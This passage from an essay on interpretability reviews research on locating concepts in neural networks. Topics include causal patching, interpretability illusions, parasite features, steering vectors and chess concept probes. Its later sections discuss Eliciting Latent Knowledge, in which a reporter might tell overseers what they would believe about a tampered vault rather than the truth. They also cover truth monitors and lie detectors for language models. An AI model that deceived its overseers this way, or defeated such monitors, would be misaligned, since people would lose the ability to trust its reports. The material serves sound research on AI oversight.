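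We can use prediction to tell useful maps from the rest. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on unfamiliar kinds of input. In one of their five tasks, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two given amounts. The simple causal model checks that the price is above the lower amount and below the upper one. They located variables like these in the language model on ordinary inputs with distributed alignment search, which uses linear maps. Then they changed a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, which made the language model less accurate.

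In their most successful method, they run the model on a new question and copy the coordinates for the causal variable into its runs on several familiar questions. If the copied coordinates keep producing the model's answer to the new question, they predict that this answer is right, because the model seems to have reached it in its usual way. If the effect depends on the rest of the familiar question, they predict that the answer is wrong.

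Huang and colleagues compared this with two established approaches, one based on the model's confidence and the other on probes chosen without regard to causal role. On familiar inputs, the causal methods did about as well as the confidence-based approach, or slightly better. On unfamiliar inputs, the copying method beat the earlier approaches by an average of 13.84 per cent on a measure of how well each method ranked right answers above wrong ones. This is good evidence that the variables are part of how the model works, since they helped to predict when it would fail. But the result supports using causal variables for prediction more than it supports linearity, because Huang and colleagues did not test non-linear maps against linear ones and took their simple causal models from earlier studies that had already checked them.

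### A complete map that projects nothing

A bridge law must hold in cases nobody has observed. The map in the proof does, because it is correct for every possible input. But it is not projectible, meaning that its success on the inputs we have checked gives us no reason to expect success on the next one. For each new mixture, someone has to work out the algorithm's answer and add another entry to the map. Fodor's econophysicist has the same problem, because his list of monetary exchanges is complete, but no part of it would have helped him predict the rest.

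The generalization test therefore has to apply to how researchers find a map as well as to the map itself. They should fit the map on some inputs, freeze it, and then test it on inputs of another kind. If they refit it for every new setting, they could get a high score in each one even if the concept were like jade, whose cases share only a name.

On this view, linearity and low complexity are useful because they make a map more likely to project to new inputs. A map with little room for special cases can succeed on many inputs only if the network treats those inputs in a regular way. But tests on new inputs can show that a simple, linear map fails or that a complex or non-linear one works. A non-linear map that keeps working on new names, sentences and instructions deserves more trust than a rotation that fails when the currency changes.

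A bridge law must also state how far its map extends to new cases. For the trained Pythia model, the evidence supports a link between some coordinates and the order of two names, including names not used to fit the map. Whether those coordinates play the same role in a sentence about three people would need a separate test.

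## Intervention consistency: why changing the output is not enough

A visitor rings a doorbell by pressing a button, which closes a circuit. An electrician can ring the same bell by touching two wires together, and can silence it by switching off the power. Both work every time, but touching the wires rings the bell even when nobody is at the door, and the power supply carries no information about visitors.

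Intervention consistency requires that when we change the network state mapped to a concept, the network's behaviour changes as the concept's role predicts. A linear map that works on new inputs can meet this requirement even if the change produces the right behaviour through a route the network doesn't normally use for that concept.

### Ablation, steering and patching

If a behaviour stops when researchers ablate (remove) part of a network's state, that part was necessary for the behaviour, at least with the rest of the network as it was. This doesn't show what the part represents, because a behaviour can also depend on parts that don't represent the concept. If the behaviour continues, the part may still have been in use, because other components sometimes compensate for a removed one.

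If a behaviour appears when researchers steer a network by adding a direction to its state, then adding that direction was sufficient to produce the behaviour, at that strength and on those inputs. This doesn't show that the network ever produces the behaviour this way without steering.

Patching can test for mediation, or whether the concept normally has its effect through this state. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of a model that reads "The capital of Germany is" while one component has the activations it had for "The capital of France is". If the model answers "Paris", the country affects the answer largely through that component.

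This reasoning is fairly reliable when researchers replace everything a component computes, but much less reliable when they replace only one direction within it, as in distributed alignment search.

### An interpretability illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the problem with a tiny network that copies its input. The network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

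y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The value h₁ holds the input but does not affect the output. The value h₂ could affect the output, but it is always 0. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

Suppose we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two states, (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), differ by 4 in h₁ and not at all in h₂. Because the direction lies at 45 degrees to both axes, the patch adds 2 to h₁ and 2 to h₂, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

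The patch produces exactly the intended output by connecting h₁ to h₂. The information comes from h₁, which is disconnected from the output, and the effect goes through h₂, which is dormant in every normal run.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which John gives Mary a drink. Earlier research had shown that the model picks the right name using attention components in layers 7 and 8, which signal the position of the repeated name, and components in later layers, which use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used distributed alignment search to look for the position signal both in that MLP and in the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer. The table shows how much of the right name's scoring lead over the wrong name each patch removed. Above 100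 per cent, the wrong name scores higher on average.

| What they patched | Inside the MLP | In the main stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect disappears when the patch leaves out the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. It would be odd for a component to carry a signal that you can transfer by copying one direction but not by copying the whole component.

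An MLP has many disconnected directions. This one has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal state have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a faithful representation can easily have a disconnected part, because a network's states vary in ways that don't affect later layers. To show this, they apply the test to h₃, the value that carries the signal in the tiny network. Increasing h₃ by 2 and decreasing h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so h₃ has a disconnected part. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with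 this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only a fifth of the effect survives, so h₃ would fail the test even though it is the correct representation.

This calculation depends on the length of the remaining vector. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling the vector to strengthen their case, but it weakens their case. With a vector of length 1, the patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the patch keeps its full effect. The same is true of the supposedly illusory direction, because its connected part points the same way. The tiny network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating its hidden values would swap the roles of the "illusory" and "faithful" directions.

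Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the experiments are stronger. The MLP patch made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three with this much influence would together change the answer. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues object, such a direction may amount to "give the other answer", and we shouldn't expect it to work on other facts.

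The two groups agree about where GPT-2 stores the position signal. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an interchange-intervention accuracy of about 70 per cent in the main stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. The groups disagree mostly about what a patch is for. Whether the route was dormant doesn't matter for controlling the model, but it matters a great deal for the claim that a state represents a concept, because a route the model doesn't use can't explain its ordinary behaviour.

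### A gender neuron that controls verbs

Makelov's illusion requires a direction with no effect. In 2026, Denis Sutter, Qing Yao, Sasha Boguraev and colleagues described a more general problem in *Parasite Features*.

In one thought experiment, researchers add a neuron to a language model that matches verbs to subjects correctly. The neuron is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour does not change. Elsewhere in the same layer, a direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

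For example, suppose that a singular subject has the value −0.5 along the number direction, and that the model writes "are" when this value is above 0. If we list gender first, the state is (−1, −0.5) for "The man next to the counter" and (1, −0.5) for "The woman next to the counter". If we then patch from the woman's sentence into the man's along a direction at 45 degrees to both axes, the patch adds 1 to each coordinate, because the gender values differ by 2. The state becomes (0, 0.5), and the model writes "The man next to the counter are". The same patch between two sentences about men changes nothing. By the standard of interchange interventions, gender therefore controls verb number in this model, even though the gender neuron has no effect on the output.

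The researchers define two kinds of direction. A unit vector is a discriminative direction for a feature if, for some threshold d, the model's state has a component along it greater than d for every input with the feature and less than −d for every input without it. A unit vector is a steering direction for a behaviour if, for some threshold s, the model shows the behaviour whenever its state's component along the vector is greater than s, and the opposite behaviour whenever it is less than −s. An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it uses differences along a discriminative direction to push states along a steering direction that is causally independent of it in the model.

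"Causally independent" is the least precise part of the definition. The researchers offer two signs of it: the features are unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are, or moving along one direction doesn't affect the decision that the other controls.

Their main theorem says when an invertible linear map can join the two. Patching one coordinate of such a map has the effect

new state = base + (r · (source − base)) × w

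where r is the direction along which the map measures the difference between source and base, and w is the direction in which it moves the base. In a rotation, r and w must be the same, which is why the example needed a compromise at 45 degrees. Other linear maps can measure along one direction, move along another and amplify the difference on the way.

The amplification has to be large enough to change the output when source and base differ in the feature, but small enough to leave it alone when they don't. Two inputs that differ in the feature are at least 2d apart along the discriminative direction. If M is the furthest that any ordinary state extends along the steering direction, a push of M + s is always enough to cross the threshold. Two inputs that share the feature differ by at most some spread, and no ordinary state comes closer to the steering threshold than some gap. So the map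 exists if the two directions aren't parallel and there is room for an amplification a such that

(M + s) / 2d < a < gap / spread

All of this can happen even if the model never links the feature to the behaviour. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions, so returning to plain rotations would reduce the problem but not remove it.

### Parasites in trained models

Real models don't contain neurons deliberately added to mislead an analysis, so the researchers looked for parasites in trained models. They used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated the whole activation vector, then applied a linear transformation to two coordinates. The researchers then patched one of those two coordinates.

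For the agreement task, they fitted maps to Pythia-1B on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new pairs. The more flexible maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number, with strong effects in many layers. Rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect. The flexible maps also did better than rotations in Qwen2-1.5B, but in GPT-2 Medium the best results from each kind were about equal.

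It is implausible that a competent model chooses between "is" and "are" by gender, so this result is alarming mainly for what it shows about the method. The addition task is more troubling because its hypothesis is plausible. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. A 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that a model might store this carry as a separate variable. If it does, copying the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

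Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99 per cent of such sums right, but attempts to find the carry variable using rotations had failed. Slightly more flexible maps, trained on 34,400 pairs, succeeded and also worked on 1,000 new test items. Someone who stopped testing here would probably report having found the carry variable.

*Parasite Features* gives three reasons to doubt it. One comes from an experiment that moved the model's state to points across the plane that the map had identified. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed only along the other. Ordinary sums of both kinds lay in a region where moving the state did not change the answer. In the same plot for subject number, a feature the model does use, singular sentences lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural sentences in the region that produces plural verbs.

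In another test, removing the whole plane from the model's state lowered accuracy on the sums from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random planes left it at 99.12 per cent on average. This doesn't prove that the model makes no use of the plane, because the drop is slightly larger than for random planes and other components may have compensated. But a model that relied on the plane for carrying should have done far worse.

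I think the most persuasive evidence is that the method worked just as well for effects that carrying never has. The researchers fitted new maps so that the carry would change the answer by each whole number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10, and every map succeeded at least 96.6 per cent of the time. Because the method can make the carry add 3 to a sum, it gives little reason to believe the result for 10. The carry variable might still exist in another form, such as a non-linear one.

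In another task, Llama judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The researchers found a map that made the topic, food or entertainment, control whether the model called the sentiment negative or positive. On average, patching across topics made the intended label 37 times more probable relative to the other. The map worked on test sentences whose nouns and adjectives had not appeared in training, the kind of test that maps fitted to untrained networks had failed.

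### Steering with a vector that has no readable content

A parasite combines a direction that researchers can read with one that steers the model. Steering can also work when the content it seems to supply isn't readable anywhere. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested six models on 12 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. For each task, Nadaf averaged a model's activations on 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average for 15 prompts without any. Adding the resulting vector to the activations in a new run often made the model do the task.

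Nadaf then tried to read the right answer from the intermediate layers with the "logit lens", which takes the model's final step, where activations become scores for words, and applies it to an earlier layer. Steering and reading each counted as successful if they worked on more than 10 per cent of examples, a rather low bar. Steering succeeded and reading failed in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, while the reverse happened in three. In five of those ten cases, a small neural network trained as a probe could find the answer, so the information was there in a form the logit lens could not reliably read. None of the decoders Nadaf tried could find it in the other five.

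The vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only in layers 28 to 32. A possible explanation is that a vector that leads a model to say "Paris" works more like the instruction "name the capital" than like a representation of Paris. Xun's Pythia experiments showed the opposite mismatch. A probe could read the answer almost perfectly, but adding its direction rarely helped. Success at either reading or steering therefore doesn't establish the other.

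Steering is also a poor way to identify a single direction. Nadaf cites work by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that induced the same behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found, in experiments with two models and five traits, that geometrically different vectors had equivalent effects on behaviour. It concludes that steering works, but that behaviour alone doesn't justify saying that a particular vector represents a concept.

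### How many explanations fit one network?

More than one mapping may pass the same strict causal tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. The network is small enough to search almost exhaustively, and exclusive-or can be computed in more than one way. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

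They looked for explanations in two ways. Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits, parts of the network that still give every right answer when the rest is removed. Each circuit had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. Starting from just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to map the algorithms' steps onto neurons with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including mappings for both algorithms.

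The mappings sort the activations of small groups of neurons into 0 and 1 and don't re-describe a whole layer, so the trick behind the triviality theorem doesn't explain why there are so many. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks they trained had exactly one mapping. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

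Some of these competing explanations are less worrying. If a network stores the same variable in two places, both locations are correct. Two algorithms with different intermediate steps are harder to reconcile. Networks this small, trained on a single easy task, may also allow unusually many explanations. Training them on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that several explanations may be fine if the purpose is prediction or control. They doubt that choosing the simplest would solve the problem, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

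### What a convincing intervention must pass

These failures suggest five checks, which are easiest to explain with the claim that some state represents a subject as plural.

The changed state should be one that the network reaches on its own. Combining parts of two normal states can violate this. If a network's normal states fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found such departures with three common methods, including alignment search. Some departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate pathways that are normally inactive, or change what the network would do in untested cases. The researchers reduced the departures, without losing accuracy, by penalising them while fitting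 the map.

A stricter version of this check compares the edited state with the state produced by actually changing the input. In *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, Sun (2026) edited an image network's activations to change a colour, then compared them with the network's activations on images re-rendered in the new hue. The best edits came within 0.17 to 0.40 per cent of those activations. For "plural", researchers would edit the state for "the key" and compare it with the state for "the keys". They would also have to check the output, because Sun found that a random operation could beat a correctly fitted one on a geometrical score while ruining the network's later behaviour.

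This check would detect the dormant route in Makelov's tiny network, where h₂ is never 2 in a normal run. But it might miss a patch that uses gender to make the verb plural, because that patch could put the state for "the man" roughly where the state for "the men" usually lies.

The effect should also be specific. Making the subject plural should change "is" to "are" without changing the tense or spoiling the sentence, and a random change of the same size shouldn't have this effect. These checks help rule out general damage as the explanation. The method also needs a control, like the attempt to make a carry add 3. If researchers can give the state an absurd role as easily as the proposed one, their success with the proposed role is little evidence for it.

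A concept usually has several consequences, and an intervention on the concept should change them together. Making a subject plural, for example, should change later pronouns to "they" as well as the next verb to "are". This requirement rules out a state that only promotes one word. It would also count against the claim that the patch in the thought experiment changes the subject's gender, since the patch alters the verb but should not make the model replace "he" with "she". But a parasite attached to the direction the model actually uses for grammatical number could change every consequence of number at once.

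Success on new words, sentence patterns and topics rules out a direction that fits only its training examples, such as one fitted to a single pair of facts. It doesn't rule out the other failures. For example, Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on new names, objects and sentence templates, and the sentiment parasite worked with new vocabulary.

So researchers also have to check that, during ordinary operation, the concept's causes change this state and the state in turn produces the concept's effects. When the subject changes from singular to plural in the input, the state should move along the same direction that changes the verb. If researchers hold the state at its singular value while the input becomes plural, the verb should tend to stay singular. Ablating the state should make agreement worse, unless researchers can show that another component has taken over. Replacing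 the whole component should work about as well as replacing only the chosen direction. The carry plane failed the ablation test, and the MLP direction failed the whole-component test.

A state that passes all five checks is part of how the network normally gets from the concept to the behaviour. It may not be the only such state, as the exclusive-or network shows, so researchers can more safely claim to have found a representation of the concept than the only one. The label may also be wrong. If every plural subject in the tests ended in "s", the state might represent that ending rather than plurality, and researchers would need to test plurals such as "children" and "mice" to find out.

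## When the network has no exact counterpart of the human concept

All five checks start from a concept that people already have, such as "plural", and test whether some state of the network plays its role. But a network may not use the same categories as people. Chess is a good domain for studying how far a network's concepts can differ from ours, because players have been naming and recording their concepts for centuries, and programs now play much better than people.

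### Four ways a concept can fit

AlphaZero, a chess system from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on its network to predict more than a hundred human concepts, including some from the scoring formula of Stockfish, a conventional chess program. For many concepts, the probes' predictions closely matched the actual values. The probes did much better on the trained network than on the raw board or an untrained network, so training had made the information easier to read.

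When a probe and the human formula disagree, the error may be in the formula. The probe for Stockfish's overall score made some of its largest errors by rating White's position higher than Stockfish did. In all 12 of these cases, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish had probably scored the board as it stood, while AlphaZero's state already reflected the coming capture. The match with Stockfish's score for "threats" also improved during training, then weakened as AlphaZero became stronger. A falling probe score can therefore mean either that a network has lost a concept or that it has refined it.

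Some concepts match only on familiar inputs. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but plays Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, much worse. They trained probes for six concepts on ordinary positions and tested them on Chess960. Their best probe for knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge) scored 83.6 per cent on ordinary positions and 72.4 per cent on Chess960. Scores dropped by about 1.5 to 12 percentage points across all the concepts and probes, less than the "10-20%" in the paper's abstract.

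Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. This conclusion may be too strong, because a knight-outpost probe trained on Chess960 positions scored only 72.5 per cent on other Chess960 positions. Chess960 positions may be harder to classify, or 40 examples per concept may be too few to train a good probe.

A human concept can also be split across several internal states. *Asking without Telling* (2020) describes a classifier that had to sort examples into its own subclasses before giving a yes-or-no answer. In the early language models BERT and ELMo, it found stable groups that were sometimes finer than the human labels, such as separate groups for large and small numbers. As with any set of alternative states, one can merge these groups under the single label "number" only if later layers treat them alike.

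A network may have a concept that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts without human labels. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had explored, and searched for a direction along which the chosen line scored higher at every step. They kept a direction only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero solve new examples, and if it fitted the network's states in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games.

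Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these directions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kinds.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop only to provoke a small pawn move, retreats, and later gives up its queen for a long-term advantage that depends on that pawn move. Schut and colleagues admit that they can't say exactly what unites the puzzles in a group. The players' improvement on new puzzles is some evidence that the groups are projectible. But the study had no control group, and the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves. If they did learn the concepts, people who lack a counterpart of a network's concept can sometimes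 acquire one.

### Networks without separate beliefs

The concept of belief might itself have no counterpart. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network, then there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston. They did not argue that human memory does work this way. Eliminativism about beliefs is the view that there are no beliefs.

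Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that everyday psychology assumes that beliefs have content, that they cause other beliefs and actions, and that they are separate enough for a person to gain or lose one at a time. They call this combination propositional modularity. If beliefs are separate in this way, a man could wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator.

They also imagine a butler who says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. We assume there is a fact about whether Clouseau used one belief, the other, or both.

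Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output, to judge whether 16 sentences such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs" were true. It also judged some new sentences correctly, such as "Cats have legs". Each weight helped store many sentences, and no part of the network stored only one. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a role in a particular answer.

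Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". It differed from the first in many places, and none of the differences could be identified as the added belief. Countless networks could store "Dogs have fur", and they thought these networks had nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe. The class of systems that believe dogs have fur would then be disjunctive, like jade, which is either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite.

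The most direct reply to Ramsey and colleagues is that the network's beliefs are separate but hard to see. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the addresses could erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding a code that picks out individual beliefs in a network would seriously undermine their argument, but they think it is up to their critics to find one.

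Other critics proposed that the belief is the pattern of activation that a sentence produces. Ramsey and colleagues answer that a network has only one pattern at a time, while beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. The belief could instead be the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern, but Ramsey and colleagues reply that these dispositions are not separately active, so they can't capture the difference between Clouseau using his belief about the hotel and using his belief about the train.

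Interventions make this last reply less convincing. If a language model's input includes both facts, researchers can replace the state that represents the hotel's closure and see whether the conclusion changes, then do the same for the train. They can therefore test which fact the model used, though backup routes can complicate the answer. Comparing weights can also exaggerate how much two networks differ, because a harmless re-coding can change the weights while preserving the variables. But these points mostly concern active states, and they leave open whether researchers can remove one stored fact from the weights and leave the rest intact.

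Another reply is that everyday psychology includes no claims about how the brain stores information. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that there can be tables and chairs even if scientific theories don't include the middle-sized objects we talk about every day. We could then keep using the word "belief" and attribute beliefs based on what a system says and does, but this would not identify a particular state for a lie detector to detect.

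### When a change of theory eliminates a category

A theory can be badly wrong about something that exists. Astronomers before Copernicus were wrong about how the planets move, but the planets existed. In other cases, the thing itself turns out not to exist, as with caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought heat was made of. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling the two kinds of case apart, and call the decision a judgment call.

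They reject the most lenient view, which they attribute to William Lycan. He was willing to give up large parts of what we ordinarily say about belief and still hold that we had been talking about belief all along. They object that by that standard we could say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen.

John Bickle, one of the New Wave reductionists, agreed that networks of this kind could threaten belief, but argued that work on reduction supplies a principled rule. He treated a theory as a family of models rather than a list of sentences. Where a theory change falls on the range from smooth to bumpy then depends on how much the old models must change to match models of the new theory, and on whether the things they describe have counterparts in it.

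This improves on asking whether two theories merely seem very different, because it directs attention to specific parts of the old theory. Suppose a network has separate states that guide its inferences and assertions, but these states change whenever it is given a new role. We might keep "belief" and drop the assumption that beliefs are stable. If no separate state guided its inferences or assertions, the case for elimination would be much stronger. Bickle's approach can rank these cases, but someone still has to decide how much correction is too much.

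### The diamond and the camera

A network can also track a fact that people care about using concepts they don't share. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor takes in camera footage and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show. People approve plans whose predicted video shows the diamond in its place. But a plan might produce that video by replacing the diamond with a fake or by tampering with the camera.

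To predict the video in such a case, the predictor must somehow account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People would supply the training labels for cases simple enough for them to judge.

The predictor may have no single state for "the diamond is in the room". In one example from Christiano and colleagues, it keeps a record of what is at each point in space. A reporter could search these records for the diamond and check whether its position is inside the vault. This reporter, which they call the direct translator, applies something like a bridge law from the predictor's terms to ours. A second possible reporter, the human simulator, uses only the plan and the videos, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

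| What happens | What the camera shows | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond openly | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief puts a crude picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond | An obvious picture | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the video perfectly | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can judge the first three cases correctly, and the two reporters agree on them. A case is checkable if a person who sees the evidence reaches the right answer. The simulator gives the person's answer, and the translator gives the right answer as long as the predictor has the facts right. These answers are the same in every checkable case, including those held out for testing, so more checkable examples would not help tell the reporters apart.

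The translator and the simulator disagree only when the evidence would mislead a person, and people can't label those cases reliably. Mistakes in the labels even favour the simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 cases, a perfect simulator matches all 1,000 labels and a perfect translator matches 990. A truth probe trained on human labels has the same problem, because it may have learned what people would accept as true.

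One remedy is to have someone plan the tampering and label the result, since that person knows what happened even if other viewers are fooled. But a reporter could then learn to simulate a better-informed person. Labellers could discover more with help from other AI systems, but there may still be facts they can't discover.

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalties that might favour the translator. Penalising complexity could instead favour a reporter that simulates a person, because translating from a very large predictor may be more complicated. Another penalty discourages reporters that depend on the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. But a reporter might learn to answer "yes" as soon as it is clear that either the diamond will be safe or a person will think so.

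Christiano and colleagues intend these counterexamples as worst cases. They reject a method if they can describe a plausible situation where it fails, so they have not shown that it would fail on an actual network.

An intervention could in principle distinguish the two reporters. If researchers changed the predictor's record of the diamond's position but held the predicted video fixed, only the translator's answer would change. But they would have to know which of the predictor's states record that position, which is part of what they wanted to find out.

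Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the task of matching a predictor's model of the world to ours. A model's ontology is the set of things it uses to describe the world. The predictor might use atoms where people use solid objects, or social patterns where people use individuals. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the predictor's categories are neither finer nor coarser than ours and may have no short explanation.

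### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth has proposed a more optimistic view, the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which argues against the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that some compact summaries of the world are useful enough for prediction that many different kinds of mind should converge on them. If the concepts people care about are among these summaries, a capable network should have counterparts of them.

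Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent's concept is guaranteed to be translatable into another's terms. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium. Alice explains what the chunks have in common by their temperature, which meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once she knows the temperature, the details of one chunk tell her nothing more about the other.
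- **Redundancy.** She can work out the temperature from either chunk alone.

Bob may use quite different hidden variables, as long as they also satisfy mediation. His variables must then contain any information that the two chunks share. Each chunk reveals the temperature, so Bob's variables determine it.

The converse also holds. Bob could use the complete state of the first chunk as his hidden variable, because he would then have nothing left to learn about that chunk from the second. A concept guaranteed to be translatable must therefore be recoverable from the first chunk alone and, by the same argument, from the second alone. Wentworth and Lorell show that both results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

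The theorem shows that a translation exists, but it doesn't give a way to find it or guarantee that it will be simple. Even if "the diamond is in the room" met both conditions, we would still have to distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator.

Many concepts may not meet the conditions. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a system need not have any variable that meets both conditions. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into parts, because a different division can change what information the parts share. One could argue that some divisions are favoured because physical influences are mostly local, but it is less clear what the natural parts of a conversation or a lie would be.

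*Natural Abstractions* separates the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the mathematical account of what those abstractions are. The mathematical account could be correct even if the hypothesis is false. Evidence from language and image networks is hard to interpret because these networks learn mostly from text and photographs that people produced, so any concepts they share with us may come from that data.

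AlphaZero is a better test in this respect, since it learned without human games. It developed states corresponding to many human chess concepts, which supports a modest version of the hypothesis. But people invented the rules of chess, and some of the concepts, such as being in check, follow almost directly from those rules. The match with "threats" later weakened, and some directions fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Both findings count against the idea that a stronger learner will have only our concepts. The Chess960 results suggest that a match can also depend on familiar arrangements of the pieces. None of these experiments directly tested mediation or redundancy.

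### What to claim when the match is partial

A partial match between a network state and a human concept can support a useful claim if researchers specify which part of the concept's role the state fills. For example, a state might differ between true and false sentences without affecting what the network infers from them. Calling that state the network's belief would be misleading, but it is reasonable to say that it carries information about truth on the inputs tested.

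The claim should also state its domain, or range of inputs, in terms anyone can check, such as "positions from ordinary chess games". A domain such as "positions that the network understands" would be circular.

Researchers should report results separately for each kind of input. When Lomasov and colleagues trained and tested their best probe on a mixture of ordinary chess and Chess960, it scored 82.2 per cent on knight outposts, but that figure doesn't show how well the probe did on Chess960 alone.

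In the vault example, the domain depends on how people established the truth. If they judged only from the video, their labels support the reporter's answers only in cases where the video is enough to tell. If inspectors opened the vault after each test, the labels also support its answers in some cases where the video was misleading, but not in cases where a fake diamond is good enough to fool the inspectors.

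A monitor needs a third output besides "yes" and "no" for inputs outside its domain. For example, a lie detector validated only on role-play should give no verdict on an arithmetic question.

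## What would show that a model believes something

A lie detector confined to its domain can show, at best, that a network represents a sentence as false, not that the network believes it is false. An editor of fantasy novels keeps track of which sentences are true in the story and corrects the ones that aren't, but she doesn't believe in dragons. We can tell because she never relies on dragons existing when she is outside her work. A belief should fit the real world, and whoever holds it relies on it when deciding what to do.

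Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a language model could have beliefs even though it was trained to predict the next word. Critics who argue that predicting the next word is all these models do, they say, confuse what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, and we still ended up tracking the truth about many things. Tracking the truth might likewise help a network predict text.

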